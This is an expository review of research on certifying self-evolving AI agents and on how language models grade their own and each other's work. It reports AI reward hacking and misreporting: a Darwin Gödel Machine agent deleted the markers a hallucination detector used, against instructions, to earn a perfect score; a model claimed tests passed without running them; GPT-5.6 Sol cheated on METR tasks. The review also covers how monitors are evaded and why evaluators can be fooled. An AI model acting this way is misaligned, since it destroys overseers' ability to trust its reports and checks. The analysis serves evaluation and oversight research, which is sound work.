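### Two frameworks from 2026

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, which builds on Wu and colleagues' gate. SEA keeps the language model frozen and lets the agent change its instructions, tools and settings. Since these changes can affect the tasks and data the agent encounters later, the gate subtracts a penalty for this shift from its cautious estimate of the gain. It accepts a change if the result is no lower than a tolerance set at or slightly below zero. If the tolerance is below zero, small losses could build up again.

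Sengupta hasn't proved that the combined system is safe when the agent generates its own proposals and data. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These runs left out the gate because it took too long, so they don't show how well the gate works.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that Wu and colleagues call Safe Harness. A harness is the software around a language model, including its prompts and tools. The framework's gate checks a revision for gains on tasks the agent has been failing and limits the average change on tasks it has been solving. Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks, and the gate allows an average change of up to 5 points on the rest. In the worst case, that change is all loss and lowers the overall score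 by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. Gains on the failed tasks must therefore add more than 3.5 points to the overall score, plus a margin for measurement error.

This rule stops working once the agent solves about 95% of its tasks, because even fixing all the others couldn't make up for the loss that the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues offer another rule that avoids this limit by measuring each revision's actual losses, but gathering enough evidence still takes more resources as the remaining gains shrink.

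They also tested 288 proposed changes on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and the gate accepted only two. Later measurements suggested that 26% to 39% of the changes met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. A change could meet this lenient target without being an overall improvement, but the gate rejected at least one change that further runs showed to improve the score on the later test set by at least 5.6 points. The 48 validation tasks were too few to rule out that the gain on failed tasks was too small.

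### What the test doesn't cover

All these tests apply to a stated range of questions, and the mix of questions people ask may change. Suppose a revision gains 5 points on programming questions and loses 10 on legal ones. If 80% of the questions are about programming, the revision is 2 points better overall. If only half are, it is 2.5 points worse. Testing more questions from the old mix would only strengthen the evidence for the 2-point gain. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error control in Feng and colleagues' approach requires data from the same distribution throughout. One can test each type of question separately, but that takes more questions and requires knowing which types matter. A revision can also change the mix itself, for example if people start bringing harder problems to a better system.

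The answer key may be wrong as well. If 10% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, a true gain of 2 points will look like 1.6, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. Systematic errors, which occur in published AI benchmarks, are worse because they can favour the less accurate method, and asking more questions doesn't remove them. A complete answer key is sometimes impossible to get. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer that doctors check against diagnoses made within 30 months. Some patients never get a clear diagnosis, doctors may disagree, and the test result can affect whether anyone looks for cancer.

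Finally, a system may try to improve the test itself. Evidence collected under the old test can't justify this, because the old test doesn't measure whether its own standard is right. Wang and colleagues note that if a system can change its test, something must check those changes, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes to the local evaluator only when its verdicts differ from those of a real-world evaluator. Such a disagreement is a good reason to change a test, but the real-world evaluator then becomes part of the trusted base.

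## How current AI systems judge their own work

Researchers can measure how well language models judge their own work by having them review their answers, then scoring the outcome with an answer key. To interpret the result, readers need to know whether the model received any information from the key during its review.

### Asking a model to check its answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested four models on school maths problems, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with access to the review. It could do up to two rounds of review and revision.

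Earlier studies reported large gains from having models review their own answers, but the experimenters stopped each review as soon as an answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues also got gains this way, while accuracy fell when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Two reviews, key decides when to stop | Two reviews, model decides |
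|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Several facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | Several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If a model stops revising once its answer matches the answer key, its score can't fall, because it never gets a chance to change a right answer. Even random guessing would raise the score. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right and, whenever it is told that an answer is wrong, picks one of the other three options at random. Its score will rise to 60% + 40%/3, or about 73%, although it hasn't recognised any of its own errors.

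When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to maths problems without an answer key, it kept about three-quarters of them. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reached a similar conclusion, but added that models can correct an error once somebody tells them where it is.

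Some of the drops are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 83% on the common-sense questions, a difference of two questions out of 200. But Huang and colleagues tried three review instructions with this model, and none raised its score above the score of its first answers.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" gives simpler explanations for two reported successes of AI models correcting their own work. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems and scored 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. However, taking the most common answer from nine separate responses scored 88.2%. On a writing task, having the model review its work raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review instructions described the task more fully than the original ones had. When the original instructions were improved, the first attempt scored 81.8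 and reviewing lowered it to 75.1.

Each review concerns a single answer, but a developer could also revise a model's method by having it review every answer. Huang and colleagues tested this revision and found that it was usually less reliable than answering without review, which they could determine only because they had the answer key.

### Later results

These models are now three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, and later studies report more mixed results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark for self-correction, reports significant gains, particularly on complex multi-step reasoning tasks. Models improved both with and without outside sources, but more steadily with them. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes unaided self-correction as brittle and useful mostly for large models that already reason well.

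Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over different tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that researchers should measure self-correction task by task, with the same model writing, criticising and revising each answer, and stop asking whether it works in general. It also warns that gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

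*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models the true answer before asking them to improve their reasoning. This should make it easier to find a flaw in the first attempt, so failure would be a bad sign for correction without the answer. Longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy, both in ordinary models and in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because hard questions could produce both, but it suggests that a longer review isn't evidence of a better one.

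### The generation–verification gap

A model may be bad at repairing an answer and still be able to pick the best of several. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability. They had each model write 128 answers to every question, rate each answer, and keep those it rated highly. The generation–verification gap is

J(answers the model keeps) − J(all its answers),

where J is the share of right answers according to a key.

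Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and it approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It then keeps 64% of its answers (48% that are right and 16% that are wrong). Of the answers it keeps, 75% are right, so the gap between their accuracy and that of all its answers is 15 percentage points. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however few answers it kept.

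Song and colleagues used the model's own ratings and a key from outside the model. They also used the key to determine how strict each filter should be, so the results include a little outside help.

On maths problems, most of the smallest models had a gap of zero or less, while the larger ones could usually improve their score by filtering. On trivia questions, every model's gap was below one point. The largest of the Qwen-2 models got about 41% of these questions right, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had expected this, because recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it.

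The researchers expected more from Sudoku, because checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. On 288 small puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't reliably check even a four-by-four grid.

Song and colleagues also had some models rate other models' answers. The gap grew when the model doing the rating was more capable, and shrank when the model writing the answers was more capable, because its errors were harder to spot. A weaker model's ratings didn't always help a stronger one. These results suggest that a gate may work poorly if it uses the present method M to rate the answers of a better successor M′.

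### Training on approved answers

A developer can also train the model on the answers it approved, which produces a revised method, and repeat the process with the new model. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models on the maths problems. Accuracy rose at first, but the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size.

For the two smaller models, part of the first gain came from learning the required answer format, which an examiner who accepted any format wouldn't have counted as progress.

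Training also made the models' answers less varied. A single attempt became more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare right answers, so the filter removed them and later training reinforced common wrong ones. The single-attempt score doesn't reveal this loss, just as the measured score didn't reveal the loss in the earlier chain of updates.

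The models' ratings of their own answers were a poor guide to quality. When Song and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, every model's most common score for its own answers was 10. The ratings could still help if better answers got higher scores on average, but a developer who took them literally would think that most models had little room to improve.

Different ways of asking for a rating catch different errors. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three rating methods each produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three increased it to 3.7. A system can therefore judge its own work better by questioning itself in several ways, although it will still miss an error that affects all of them.

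### When models grade other models

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-grading, but the judge may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer, average | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
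| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

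Some of this agreement may be due to the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, which would lead even unrelated models to the same mistake. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. These effects could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models, whose few remaining errors may be concentrated on tricky or badly marked questions. But a judge will still miss the tempting mistakes it shares with the model it grades.

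Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for the others. The judges gave weaker models too much credit and stronger models too little. To see why, suppose a judge gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and two other models give the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions where they and the judge are both wrong:

- The weaker model gets 60 right and is wrong on all 20 of the judge's errors. It shares 12 of those wrong answers, so the judge gives it 72.
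- The stronger model gets all of the judge's 80 right, plus 10 of the other 20. It shares six of the remaining ten wrong answers, so the judge gives it 86.

The true difference is 30 points, but the judge measures only 14. Grading a revision against the old method's answers, as in the earlier example, is the extreme case, because the judge is then one of the methods being compared.

In practice, a judge often sees the answer it is grading, and might recognise a mistake it would have made itself. So these figures don't give the error rate of every model judge. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring that rate against correct answers, separately for each pair of judge and model, since some judges were especially generous to models from their own company.

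*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity between models with a metric that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that judges favour models similar to themselves. Replacing a self-grading model with a leading model from another company may therefore provide less independence than expected.

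### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes beyond grading answers and revises the system that produces them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some software that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model stays the same throughout, while the agent rewrites the software around it. Each round goes as follows:

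1. The system picks an agent from its archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants.
2. That agent looks through the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and those that do well go on to more tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

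The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed before each rewrite. Its archive also accepts agents that score worse than their parents. This helped in one run, because the best agent descended from two versions that had done worse than the versions before them, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools. They had also started making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best attempt.

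Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. They tested this by having the original agent make all the changes, and found that progress soon slowed. Keeping only the latest agent instead of an archive also gave worse results. Both comparisons support the design, though they measure the quality of the revisions only through the same coding tests.

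The tests were independent of the agents, but the search used the test results many times. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5 on the larger set, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents on a small test. The 50% score on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search and may be too high for the same reason.

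Testing the agents on tasks from the other benchmark gives better evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, and the original scored 20.0%. This suggests that the revised software was better at coding, though the second gain is modest.

### A perfect score from a missing record

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce how often the language model made up the results of commands. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

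To detect when the model imitated a tool instead of using one, the experimenters had the software add special markers to its record whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was imitated. Agents scored higher for avoiding such imitations, and the highest score was 2.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by detecting imaginary results and removing them. Another had reached a perfect score of 2 after only two changes to the original code. It had deleted the code that added the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. Imaginary results could still occur, but the detector could no longer find them.

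The experimenters had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this sort of cheating was more common when they didn't. But hiding the code wasn't enough, because the agent could still rewrite the software that produced the evidence. An independent gate needs evidence from a source that the revision can't change. In this experiment, a separate program could have recorded each command as it ran.

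*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can also change the procedure for making changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, has fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to it, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines rather than only each agent's own score.

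*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes fixed, human-designed loops as a limitation and argues that agents should evaluate and adapt their own ways of learning. Fixed loops may hold agents back, but the agent that deleted the markers shows why developers would want to keep at least the way evidence is collected fixed, even if they let the agent change how it learns.

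### Faulty tests and cheating in 2026

Tests written by people can be wrong even when no agent interferes with them. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, and assumed all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of all tasks in the benchmark have faulty tests.

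Faulty tests probably don't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, since a test that rejects correct solutions lowers the old agent's score as well as the new one's. They matter more when two strong systems are only a few points apart. One could then score higher by producing the particular solution that a faulty test accepts, even if the other solved more problems correctly. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a new model might score higher because it remembers more solutions.

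Cheating creates a different problem, because evaluators must decide how to score it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating, and fails three.

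| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 40% |
| As success | 70% |
| Leaves those runs out | 57% |

The model's 50% point is below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two. None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated may underestimate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for something other than that ability. Leaving the run out could also mislead if the model tends to cheat on tasks it can't do.

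METR is independent of OpenAI, and its result concerns a whole model, not a single answer. But if a new model cheats more than the old one, the rule for scoring cheating could determine whether it appears to be an improvement. Evaluators should choose a rule before they see the results, or report the comparison under each rule.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

AI companies also want to know how much their models contribute to building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. Anthropic published such evidence in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction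 while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's own models rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, using evidence from Anthropic's internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

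A biased rater might get the 26% wrong but still show the trend correctly if the bias stayed the same from February to August. The trend would be less reliable if the ratings reflected changes in the rater or in how staff described their work. People could check this by rating a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings.

The index measures who does the work, not how good the work is, so even an accurate figure can't by itself establish that a successor is more reliable. A model could lead a quarter of the research and produce worse results than people would have, or lead very little of it and contribute the most important ideas.

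According to Mint, Anthropic also reported that automatic monitoring examined more than a billion of its research agents' decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These figures don't measure how many bad actions the monitors miss. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitors rarely detect it. One way to find out is to insert known bad actions and count how many are caught.

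METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of staff opinion. The review also objects that the report overlooks that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR didn't build the models or write the report, but its review assesses an argument about risk, not whether one model is better than another.

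Researchers outside the companies want more data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking several measures together, including how research spending is divided between capital and labour and whether people's ability to oversee the work keeps up with its pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from incomplete information that companies choose to release. A company that controls the records can decide which measurements outsiders see, even if every number it publishes is correct.

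Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work within the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees. They could then choose which work records to examine, instead of relying on a selection by the company or its models.
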